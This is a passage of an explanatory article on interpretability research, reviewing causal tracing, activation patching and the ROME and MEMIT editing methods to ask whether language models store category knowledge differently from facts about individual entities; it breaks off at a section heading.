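# Whether language models store and retrieve knowledge of categories differently from facts about individual entities

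## What the question means and how it is tested

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They pick up many facts in the process, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have tried for some years to find where those facts are stored. Most of their work concerns named things, such as which city a building is in or which company makes a product. Much less of it concerns general knowledge about categories, such as what a publisher is or that crows are birds. Whether a model stores and retrieves the two kinds of knowledge in the same way matters to anyone who corrects a model by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They would want to know whether a new definition of "publisher" also changes what the model says about particular publishers.

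### One publisher and three prompts

Take Victoria University Press, a New Zealand publisher in Wellington, and three unfinished sentences for a model to complete:

- Victoria University Press is a type of
- Victoria University Press is in the city of
- The definition of publisher is

"Publisher" completes the membership prompt, which tests *category membership*, the knowledge that an entity belongs to a category (also called the is-a relation). "Wellington" completes the city prompt, which tests an *instance-level fact*, a fact about one named entity. The definition prompt names no entity, and its answer is a *category definition*, such as "a company that prints and distributes books or other media". The membership and definition wordings come from *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which used them to study the concept "publisher" in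 the model Llama 2. The city prompt is worded like those in studies of individual facts.

General knowledge also includes *facts about kinds*. "Publishers sell books" is true of publishers in general, but it does not define "publisher" or mention a particular one.

The three prompts differ in more than the kind of knowledge they test. A model with no knowledge of this press could still guess "publisher" from the word "Press", but nothing in the name indicates that it is in Wellington, and "Victoria" might well lead a model to guess Melbourne. The answers also differ in length. A city's name is a word or two, while definitions in the dataset of Wang, Mao and colleagues average about 13 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. So if an experiment finds a difference between such prompts, the kind of knowledge may not be the cause.

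### What studies call "conceptual"

Researchers define "conceptual knowledge" differently. Wang, Mao and colleagues reserve the term for definitions and call category membership "instantial knowledge". *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of about 24,000 test items, uses the term for the link from an entity to its category, the links between narrower and broader categories, and the properties of categories. It treats relations between entities as factual knowledge. "Victoria University Press is a type of publisher" is therefore conceptual knowledge in *COPEN* but instantial knowledge for Wang, Mao and colleagues.

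Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, define a concept as a collection of related inputs. Their inputs are sentences about birds, dogs, organ systems and car parts, such as a statement that bronchioles are smaller branches within the lungs. These are mostly facts about kinds, with a few definitions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses "concept" more broadly, to include Tokyo being part of Japan, which is a fact about one named city. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, contrast general rules of mathematics and physics with "instances", meaning worked numerical examples such as √(16+9) = 5.

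Two papers can both report where a model stores "concepts" and have results that neither support nor contradict each other, because they tested different kinds of knowledge. "Concept-level knowledge" is a useful umbrella term for category membership, definitions and facts about kinds, as long as the writer always says which of these an experiment tested.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

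The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens. "Space Needle", for example, becomes "Space", "Need" and "le". It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 layers, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 and GPT-2 XL has 48.

At every position the model keeps a running state, and each layer adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe each layer's update with a simple sum:

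$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + m_{l,i} + a_{l,i}$$

Here h is the state at token i after layer l, a is the contribution of the attention module and m that of the MLP module. Attention moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, using only the state it finds there. The model reads its prediction for the next token off the final state at the last token of the prompt.

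In models of this type, attention lets a position draw on tokens to its left but not on tokens to its right. When the model processes "Victoria University Press", it therefore has no information about the rest of the sentence. The states over the name are the same in the membership prompt and the city prompt, at every layer. Any difference in how the model handles the two prompts must lie in which of those states the answer depends on and in what the model does at the later tokens. In the definition prompt, by contrast, "The definition of" comes before "publisher", so the model can already use the question when it processes that word.

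### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a procedure for finding which states an answer depends on. It needs a prompt that the model already completes correctly, and it runs the model three times.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher saves all the internal states and notes the probability of the correct answer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and repeated the run ten times with fresh noise. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of the correct answer drops.
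3. **Corrupted run with restoration.** The noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the damaged state with the saved clean one. All later computation then proceeds as normal.

If the correct answer comes back, the restored state was carrying information that the answer needs. The measure is the *indirect effect*:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

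where o is the correct answer. Repeating the third run for every token and every layer gives a grid of indirect effects, and the mean over many prompts is the average indirect effect.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". "Seattle" has probability 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 when noise is added to the four tokens of "The Space Needle". Suppose that restoring the clean MLP outputs at "le", the last token of the name, raises the probability to 0.600 (an invented figure; the other two are measured). The indirect effect is then 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599. A full return to the clean-run probability would be a gain of 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. Hase and colleagues often divide the indirect effect by this full gain to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65.

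Few prompts give results this clear. Over the 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, leaving an average drop of less than 19 percentage points to explain.

Restoring a single MLP output usually has almost no effect, because the information builds up over several layers. Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten neighbouring layers together and plotted the result near the middle of the range, so a peak "at layer 17" stands for layers 13 to 22. Hase and colleagues used ten layers for the Space Needle and five in most of their other work, so their layer numbers are also approximate.

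The need for a correct answer also limits which knowledge researchers can trace. In 2022 Peng and colleagues gave small models an entity and 21 candidates, and had them pick the candidate in the same category as the entity. Without extra training, BERT did best of the base-size models in their main comparison, but it was right only 20.3% of the time, against 79.5% for people. Early tracing work on categories could therefore use only the part of this knowledge that small models had, though the result is little evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

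### Patching from a different prompt

Causal tracing is one version of *activation patching*, a more general method that copies an internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the main alternative to adding noise, which is to replace the subject with a similar one. For example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the other is "The Colosseum is in". If copying a state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the state contains information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers can measure this shift by the probability of "Paris" or by the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome".

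Noise removes all information about the subject at once, including that it is a landmark, that it is a tower, and which tower it is, while a swap changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this as the main reason to prefer swaps, and show how the choice of second prompt determines what an experiment can find. Changing the Colosseum to the Louvre tests where the model handles the landmark, and changing "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of" tests where it picks the attribute to recall.

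The choice of replacement name is crucial when testing categories. Replacing Victoria University Press with Cambridge University Press changes the city but not the category. This swap works well for the city prompt, but both runs of the membership prompt end in "publisher", so there is no changed answer to restore. Tracing membership requires a replacement from another category, such as a river or a football club, which changes nearly everything else about the subject as well. Patching between the membership prompt and the city prompt would isolate how the model processes the question, but it could not show anything about how the model processes the name, because the states there are identical in both prompts.

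The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean states into a corrupted run, as causal tracing with noise always does, shows which states are *sufficient* to restore an answer. Copying corrupted states into a clean run shows which are *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two methods can give different results. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one does not bring the answer back, so the first method misses both. The second method finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer.

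Researchers on this topic still use noise, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that it had fallen out of use. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the same three runs and the same formula in 2026, on GPT-J, Llama 3 and two Qwen models. The choice between noise and swaps matters because Zhang and Nanda found that the two can give quite different results for the same model.

### What "stored differently" could mean

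The phrase covers at least four claims, and a model could satisfy one without the others.

The claim could be about layers. Restoring MLP outputs at "Press" would then best recover "publisher" at one depth and "Wellington" at another, and the curve for the definition prompt, measured at the word "publisher", would peak at its own depth. If depth makes no difference, the three curves should rise and fall together. Because each point on a curve usually covers five or ten layers, a gap of two or three layers between peaks is weak evidence.

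The difference could instead be in the modules, even at the same depth. Restoring MLP outputs might bring back "Wellington", while the definition might return only when attention outputs are restored. The model might recall membership from memory, as it must recall the city, or attention might pass along what the word "Press" already indicates. Under the opposite hypothesis, the balance between MLP and attention would be about the same for all three prompts.

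A third possibility is that the two kinds of knowledge depend on different *token positions*. Tracing often finds the strongest MLP effect at the last token of a name, but not always. Meng and colleagues found that when a model recalled the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" did not. Similarly, the answer "publisher" might depend on the state at "Press", and the answer "Wellington" on a state earlier in the name. If position makes no difference, both answers should depend on the same token. The definition prompt adds little to this comparison because its one-word subject has few token positions.

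Tracing cannot settle the last claim, which concerns *weights*, because two pieces of knowledge may pass through the same module at the same layer and token and still rely on different weights in that module. Meng and colleagues treated storage in weights as a separate hypothesis and tested it by model editing, that is, changing weights so that the model gives a new answer to a chosen question. Their editing method includes a term that holds the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" steady while some other fact about the subject changes, which presupposes that other facts can be changed without changing category membership.

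The test for the three prompts is to edit the model's definition of "publisher" and then ask the other two questions again. If definition and membership share weights, the model should tend to stop calling Victoria University Press a publisher. If they have separate weights, only the definition should change. The answer "Wellington" should stay the same in both cases. Neither outcome would be conclusive. A model might work out membership from the definition each time, in which case the edit would change the membership answer without any shared storage. Hase and colleagues also found that edits often succeed at layers where tracing had not located the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the original knowledge was stored.

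## How a model recalls a fact about one entity

Research from 2022 and 2023 on two small models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, produced an account of how models recall facts about individual entities, and later research still builds on it. As the model processes an entity's name, its MLP modules add information about the entity to the hidden state at the name's last token. Attention then moves the information relevant to the question to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This research was not designed to test knowledge of categories, but it provides a baseline for comparison.

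### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took the facts from CounterFact, their own dataset of 21,919 statements about people, places, companies and products. They let the model continue each sentence, kept the texts in which it generated the correct answer before any other capitalised word, and used everything before the answer as the prompt.

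Restoring a single clean state in either of two regions recovered much of the 18.6 percentage points of probability that the correct answer had lost to noise. The early site is at the last subject token. Its effect peaked at layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0), where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. The late site is in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. It was expected, since the model's prediction is produced there, but nobody had reported the early site before.

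The two sites depend on different modules. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs around layer 17 raised the answer's probability by 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there raised it by at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability from 8.47% to 16.5%.

Results vary a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window of MLP outputs for each prompt, the probability rose to an average of 23.6%, close to the 27.0% of the clean run. Picking the best of many windows inflates that figure somewhat, but the best place also differs between prompts, as the Mitsubishi Electric case showed.

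A clean state in a low layer could help because it already contains the fact, or it might only identify the subject, leaving later modules to supply the fact. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the clean state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. The low layers therefore seem to identify the subject, and the MLP modules in the middle layers seem to use that identity to supply facts about it.

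Later work supports the first half of this. *Patchscopes* (2024) had a model put its own internal states into words and found that the state at the end of a name such as "the summer Olympics of 1996" represents more and more of the name over the early layers. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that a simple linear classifier can almost separate the states of different entities in early layers.

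Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP module takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum of these outputs to the last token. They saw similar traces in GPT-J, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and two smaller versions of GPT-2, although the traces peaked at different layers.

### From tracing to editing: ROME and MEMIT

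Meng and colleagues used an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether middle MLP modules store facts. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP module as a memory that maps *keys* to *values*, so that Wk ≈ v. The key k is a vector that represents the subject, and the value v is what the module adds to the state. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

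1. **Find the key.** The model processes the name after various short random texts. The average activation inside the MLP module at the last subject token is the key k\*.
2. **Find the value.** An optimiser searches for an output vector v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the module's output at that token.
3. **Change the weights.** ROME computes a new matrix that returns v\* for the key k\*:

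$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and keeps the disturbance to other memories small.

The key represents only the subject, not the question asked about it. Everything this module supplies about the Space Needle, including that it is a tower, is therefore in one value vector, and an edit to the city replaces the whole vector. This is why ROME needs its term for "[subject] is a", though the term does not always preserve the subject's category. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to treat Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote in one sample that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, as if it were office software. They called this "essence drift" and saw less of it in the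 larger GPT-J.

ROME worked well overall. Across 7,500 edits at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of their tracing results, but Hase and colleagues have disputed that inference.

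ROME changes one fact in one layer, and performance drops after a few dozen edits in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor, MEMIT, that writes thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. They repeated the freezing experiment on GPT-J and chose layers 3 to 8, the range in which the MLP modules made a large difference. MEMIT first finds the state that the last subject token should have after layer 8. It then works upwards from layer 3, and each layer makes up an equal share of the remaining gap: a sixth at layer 3, a fifth of what is left at layer 4, and so on. The change to each layer's matrix is

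$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where K₁ holds the keys of all the edited subjects, R is the difference between the outputs wanted and the current ones, and C₀ represents existing memories. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 on a combined measure of success, rephrasing and unchanged neighbours, while ROME scored 50.3.

Researchers still choose layers this way. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and edited layers 3 to 10 because the difference between the effects of freezing the MLP and freezing attention was largest in those layers.

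### How the answer gets from the name to the end of the prompt

Causal tracing finds states that contain useful information, but it does not track how that information moves through the model. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tracked this movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

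Their main method, *attention knockout*, prevents one token from attending to another in a chosen range of layers. They blocked the last token's attention to the subject's tokens, or to all the other words, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

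Part of the 60% drop occurs because many prompts begin with the subject, and blocking the first token of a prompt does damage whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop for the subject was 40%, though the two peaks stayed in the same order. Information can also get past a knockout if it moved between the tokens in earlier layers.

Geva and colleagues then examined what the state over the name contains by the time attention reads it. They converted the state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, using the step that normally turns the final state into a prediction. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure this across subjects, they collected uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each one and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were among them. This share, the *attributes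 rate*, rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last subject token. Cancelling the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP modules in the early layers cut the rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues call this build-up of related tokens *enrichment*. If the name comes before the rest of the question, enrichment cannot yet single out the fact the question asks for.

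Attention makes that selection. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one attention module added a vector to the last token whose top-ranked word was the model's eventual answer. MLP modules did so in 31.3%. In the subject's state, the answer's average rank was only about 1,000. An attention module has several *heads*, which read from other tokens in parallel. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that, in four models, changing the relation in the question changed which heads read from the last subject token. The answer depended on the heads most sensitive to the relation.

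Some facts also appear to be stored in the attention weights. In 30.2% of the cases in which attention supplied GPT-2 XL's answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a piece of the name directly to the answer. One head linked "ito", the end of the baseball player Barry Zito's name, to "pitcher". This is evidence that middle MLP modules don't hold all such knowledge, and it matters for categories because a name often hints at what kind of thing it refers to.

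### Does the enriched state include the category?

When a model processes an entity's name, the top tokens at a layer sometimes include words for the entity's category. For "iPod Classic" in GPT-J, the top tokens at layer 13 included both "device", a category, and "Apple", the maker. For "Joe Montana" at layer 22, they included "quarterback". Geva and colleagues also looked at the separate vectors that make up an MLP module's output. In GPT-2 XL, they found "composer" in a vector that layer 4 added for Leonard Bernstein, and "automobile" and "vehicle" in a vector that layer 19 added for the Acura ILX, a car.

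These layers don't establish whether the category comes before other attributes. Geva and colleagues chose the examples by hand and never counted category words separately from other attributes. The printed lists are also inconsistent across layers: "device" appears for the iPod at layers 13 and 17 of GPT-J but not at 22, while "Apple" appears at 13 and 22 but not at 17. The vector that promoted "composer" also promoted "violin", "opera" and "rehearsal", so it may represent the topic of classical music more than the claim that Bernstein was a composer. And the conversion to vocabulary tokens is least reliable in early layers, which matter most for determining whether the category comes first.

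### The same two sites in diffusion models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process text from left to right, so the last subject token may matter only because it is the first position that has access to the whole name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tests models without this restriction. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and its attention runs in both directions, so even the first token of a name can draw on the rest of the sentence.

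Park and Jo compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of the same size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They added eight masked tokens after each prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first one. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in MLP modules, and a late site where attention dominated. Dream is weak evidence on its own because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

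The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. On facts that both models in a pair answered with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama 3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, the peak was at the first subject token, although edits still worked best at the last subject token.

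The length of an answer can change how well an edit works even when the kind of knowledge stays the same, so comparisons of facts with definitions need to account for length. In experiments that used MEMIT to edit facts about entities, success fell from 98% to 89% in Llama 3 and from 92% to 27% in LLaDA as the answers grew from one token to four. Adapting the method to the way diffusion models like LLaDA generate text raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers to 73%.

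### The relation takes effect before the entity

Attention knockout showed that information about the question reaches the last token before information about the subject does, but it did not show how long the gap is. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the gap by copying the last token's state from one prompt into another at every second layer and checking how the answer changed.

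For example, the prompt that receives the state could be "The capital of France is". The relation test copies in the state from "The official language of France is" and succeeds if the model now answers "French". The entity test copies in the state from "The capital of Japan is" and succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". Agarwal defined the *onset* of each effect as the first tested layer where more than 40% of copies succeeded, provided that more than 40% also succeeded at the next tested layer.

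| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap (share of depth) | Gap at thresholds of 20–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 (43%) | 4–12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 (31%) | 6–14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 (44%) | 10–20 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 (31%) | 6–14 |

The relation came first in every model and at every threshold. Agarwal reports a gap of 10 to 16 layers. The paper calls these "tested layers", but only every second layer was tested, so the gap spans five to eight tested layers. The gap also depends heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3.2 3B, it shrinks from 12 layers to 4 when the threshold rises from 40% to 50%.

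In the relation test, the copied state might have carried over the finished answer, because "French" is also the answer to the prompt that the state came from. Agarwal therefore took the state from "The official language of Japan is". At the best layer for each model, 79% to 86% of such copies produced "French", the new relation applied to the original country, and at most 11% produced "Japanese". In the middle layers, then, the last token holds something like "name the language" without a particular country attached.

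Information about the entity is present at the entity's token in early layers, but the model doesn't move it to the last token, where it predicts the answer, until late layers. In early layers, copying the state at the country's token changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the last token did almost nothing. In late layers, the pattern reversed.

The prompts are limited evidence about recall for two reasons. Only the capital and language prompts concern named entities, while the other six types ask for things like plurals, past tenses and chemical symbols. Every prompt also mentions the relation before the entity, so the state at "Japan" could already contain "Tokyo" rather than a range of facts about Japan. The order of recall probably does not depend on this wording, since Geva and colleagues found that subject information arrived at the same layers whether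 the subject came first or later. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a similar division in GPT-2 small, with an early MLP module sensitive to the relation and a late attention module sensitive to the subject. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) rejects, in its title, the idea that recall is a single unbroken sequence.

### If category membership is one more attribute

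If a model stores the fact that Victoria University Press is a publisher in the same way as the fact that it is in Wellington, both answers would come from the hidden state at "Press", and the rest of the prompt would only determine which one attention extracts. Across many entities, tracing should find the same early site for both kinds of fact. Blocking attention from the prompt's last token to the name should damage both answers when done in the same middle-to-upper layers.

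Agarwal's method allows a sharper test, which that study did not include. The test would copy the last token's state from "The Danube is a type of" into "Victoria University Press is in the city of". If the state is copied in the middle layers, the model should answer "publisher", because the state then contains the question about type but not yet the Danube. Copying it in late layers should produce "river" instead.

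ROME should also be able to change the press's category to "river" about as easily as it changes the press's location to Melbourne. Each edit would risk altering the other fact, because both would be in the same value vector.

At least two results would count against the idea. "Publisher" might become recoverable in clearly lower layers than "Wellington", which would suggest that the model retrieves the category first and the particulars afterwards. Or the model might still answer "publisher" when the MLP modules at the name are disabled, because attention heads link the word "Press" directly to publishing, much as one links "ito" to "pitcher". Distinguishing these possibilities requires names that don't reveal the category, such as Faber and Faber.

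The prediction for definitions is looser. In "The definition of publisher is", the subject is the category itself. If the model handles it like any other subject, the early site should be at the word "publisher". But the first word of a definition is often "a" or "an", and these studies of single-entity facts scored only the first token. A trace that did the same for definitions could find where the model prepares to output "a" or "an" and miss where it recalls what a publisher is.

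## Whether the layers that tracing finds are where knowledge is stored

Tracing shows that restoring the states at a layer brings the answer back, but not that the layer's weights store the fact. So if tracing found "publisher" at layer 5 and "Wellington" at layer 15, it would not follow that the model stores categories in lower layers than cities. Meng and colleagues supported the inference from tracing to storage by showing that edits worked best, on average, in roughly the layers where tracing effects were largest. Hase and colleagues found that this match does not hold for individual facts.

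### Tracing effects do not predict where edits work

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one through the model's MLP modules. They scored each layer by its largest effect at any token. The highest-scoring layer varied across facts, and for many it was in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

They then used ROME to give each fact a false new answer, at nine different layers in turn, and measured the result with a *rewrite score*:

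$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain.

In GPT-J, the size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how easily the fact could be rewritten there. If tracing locates stored facts, a larger effect should mean easier rewriting. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all nine layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%.

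ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had very little variation to explain. The 94.7% probably largely reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. But tracing did hardly better when the researchers used a harder measure, scoring the edits on rewordings of the prompt. The choice of layer then explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 points.

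They also made the editing task more like tracing. They erased the true answer, strengthened it, or trained the model to produce it despite noise on the subject, instead of inserting a false answer. The task with noise is the closest to tracing. In that task, tracing added 3.2 points when they fine-tuned five layers, the largest gain for rewrite scores across five tasks and four editing methods. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where local storage looks most plausible, tracing added 0.2 points to ROME's result. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they looked only at the last subject token.

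Successful edits at the traced layer had been the main independent evidence that the layer holds the fact. If edits succeed just as well at layers where tracing finds little, their success at the traced layer doesn't confirm that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". On this view, an edit to one layer can override what the model has built up over five or ten others.

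In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the model Alpaca-7B, whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful than the same edits to random heads. But when the researchers optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the full model. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, each of five was enough on its own. Truthfulness is a general behaviour rather than a single fact, so the result applies to stored facts only by analogy. Still, it shows that a successful edit can be weak evidence of location. The same caution applies to the results of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who edited general rules and their numerical instances at different layers.

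In a side result that bears directly on categories, Hase and colleagues measured how far each edit disturbed the model's continuations of "[subject] is a", which tend to describe the subject's main properties. Edits at later layers generally disturbed these continuations less, but did worse on the other measures. So if a researcher changes the city that a model associates with Victoria University Press, whether the model still calls it a publisher may depend on which layer the researcher edited.

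### What defenders of localisation can reply

The obvious reply is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows which states carry information about the answer while the model processes a prompt. Editing shows where a change in weights can alter the output. Hase and colleagues accept this themselves and do not dismiss tracing. They point out that it drew attention to the last subject token, and that ROME does work better there than at other tokens. (They add that nobody had checked this fact by fact either.)

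I think this reply is correct, but it gives up the claim about storage.

Restoring a clean MLP output at layer 15 could bring back "Wellington" whether the module there supplies the fact or passes on something that lower modules supplied, so tracing can't distinguish between the two.

Defenders can also point out that tracing agrees with other methods. In the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, Park and Jo compared tracing with switching off MLP modules and with a gradient-based method. All three gave nearly the same profile across layers, and the other two methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with tracing. Average editing success also followed the profile in LLaDA (0.98), but in Dream the two diverged after the early-to-middle layers. The profile therefore seems to be a real feature of these models rather than an artifact of adding noise. However, it is still a profile of activity,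 and an average can match editing success even when individual facts do not.

Hase and colleagues tested short English prompts about relations between entities, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they warn that other forms of knowledge might behave differently. Their result does not rule out a closer link between tracing and editing for definitions, for example, but anyone who relies on such a link would have to demonstrate it.

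### What an edit changes

A successful edit may not replace the model's old knowledge. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used a new tool to inspect an edit to GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, "South" (for South Africa) became the top-ranked continuation of "Elon Musk was born in" at layer 42 of 48. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" became the top-ranked continuation at layer 24. If the edit had swapped one stored country for another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that edits override the original process.

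Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) go further in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* and question whether MLP modules store knowledge at all. They challenge the *knowledge neuron thesis*, the view that models recall facts from MLP weights that work like a memory. In the original version, which Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022, a fact depends on a handful of individual neurons.

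Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which merely tends to appear with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together. Switching off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

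They also found that the early and late sites were often hard to tell apart, both for grammar and for many facts. This makes it harder to use the two sites to identify factual recall.

Their tests of ROME produced some odd results. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After an edit that made it send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. Defenders of ROME can answer that its key represents the words "Canada" or "toothache", so a prompt with a different subject would not trigger the edit even if the module did store the fact.

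Another test is harder to explain away and comes close to testing category membership. If an edit changes the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also output that Anaxagoras is a linguist. Both prompts have the same subject. ROME made the requested change in nearly every case but scored much lower on such consequences. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP modules store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Whether or not one accepts that use of the word "knowledge", a changed answer to one prompt is weak evidence that the edit changed the subject's category in the model.

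### Corrupting the relation instead of the entity

The studies of single-entity facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J added noise to the entity's name. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, used the same models and three-run procedure but added noise to the words that express the relation. Across 1,207 factual statements, recall seemed to depend instead on higher MLP layers and on attention in the middle-to-upper layers. They conclude that models store relational knowledge separately from entity knowledge, and partly in attention modules.

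Some of this shift results from adding noise to the relation words. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", those words come after the name, so the noise cannot reach the states over "The Space Needle", and restoring those states changes nothing. Such a trace therefore cannot show the early site at the last subject token, however much the model relies on it. It can show only the later part of the process, where attention was already known to matter.

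Wei and colleagues support their conclusion by editing GPT-J with ROME. Edits through the relation succeeded on all the relation questions but on only 31% of the entity questions. Edits through the entity succeeded on almost 100% of the entity questions and 91% of the relation questions. Wei and colleagues do not state exactly how the two sets of questions differ.

The experiment matters for categories because "is a type of" is itself a relation. Suppose one researcher traces "Victoria University Press is in the city of" with noise on the name, and another traces "Victoria University Press is a type of" with noise on "is a type of". The second trace would probably point to higher layers and a larger role for attention. Wei and colleagues obtained a similar shift without changing the kind of knowledge, so this difference would not by itself show that the model stores categories differently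 from cities.

### The same fact in different words

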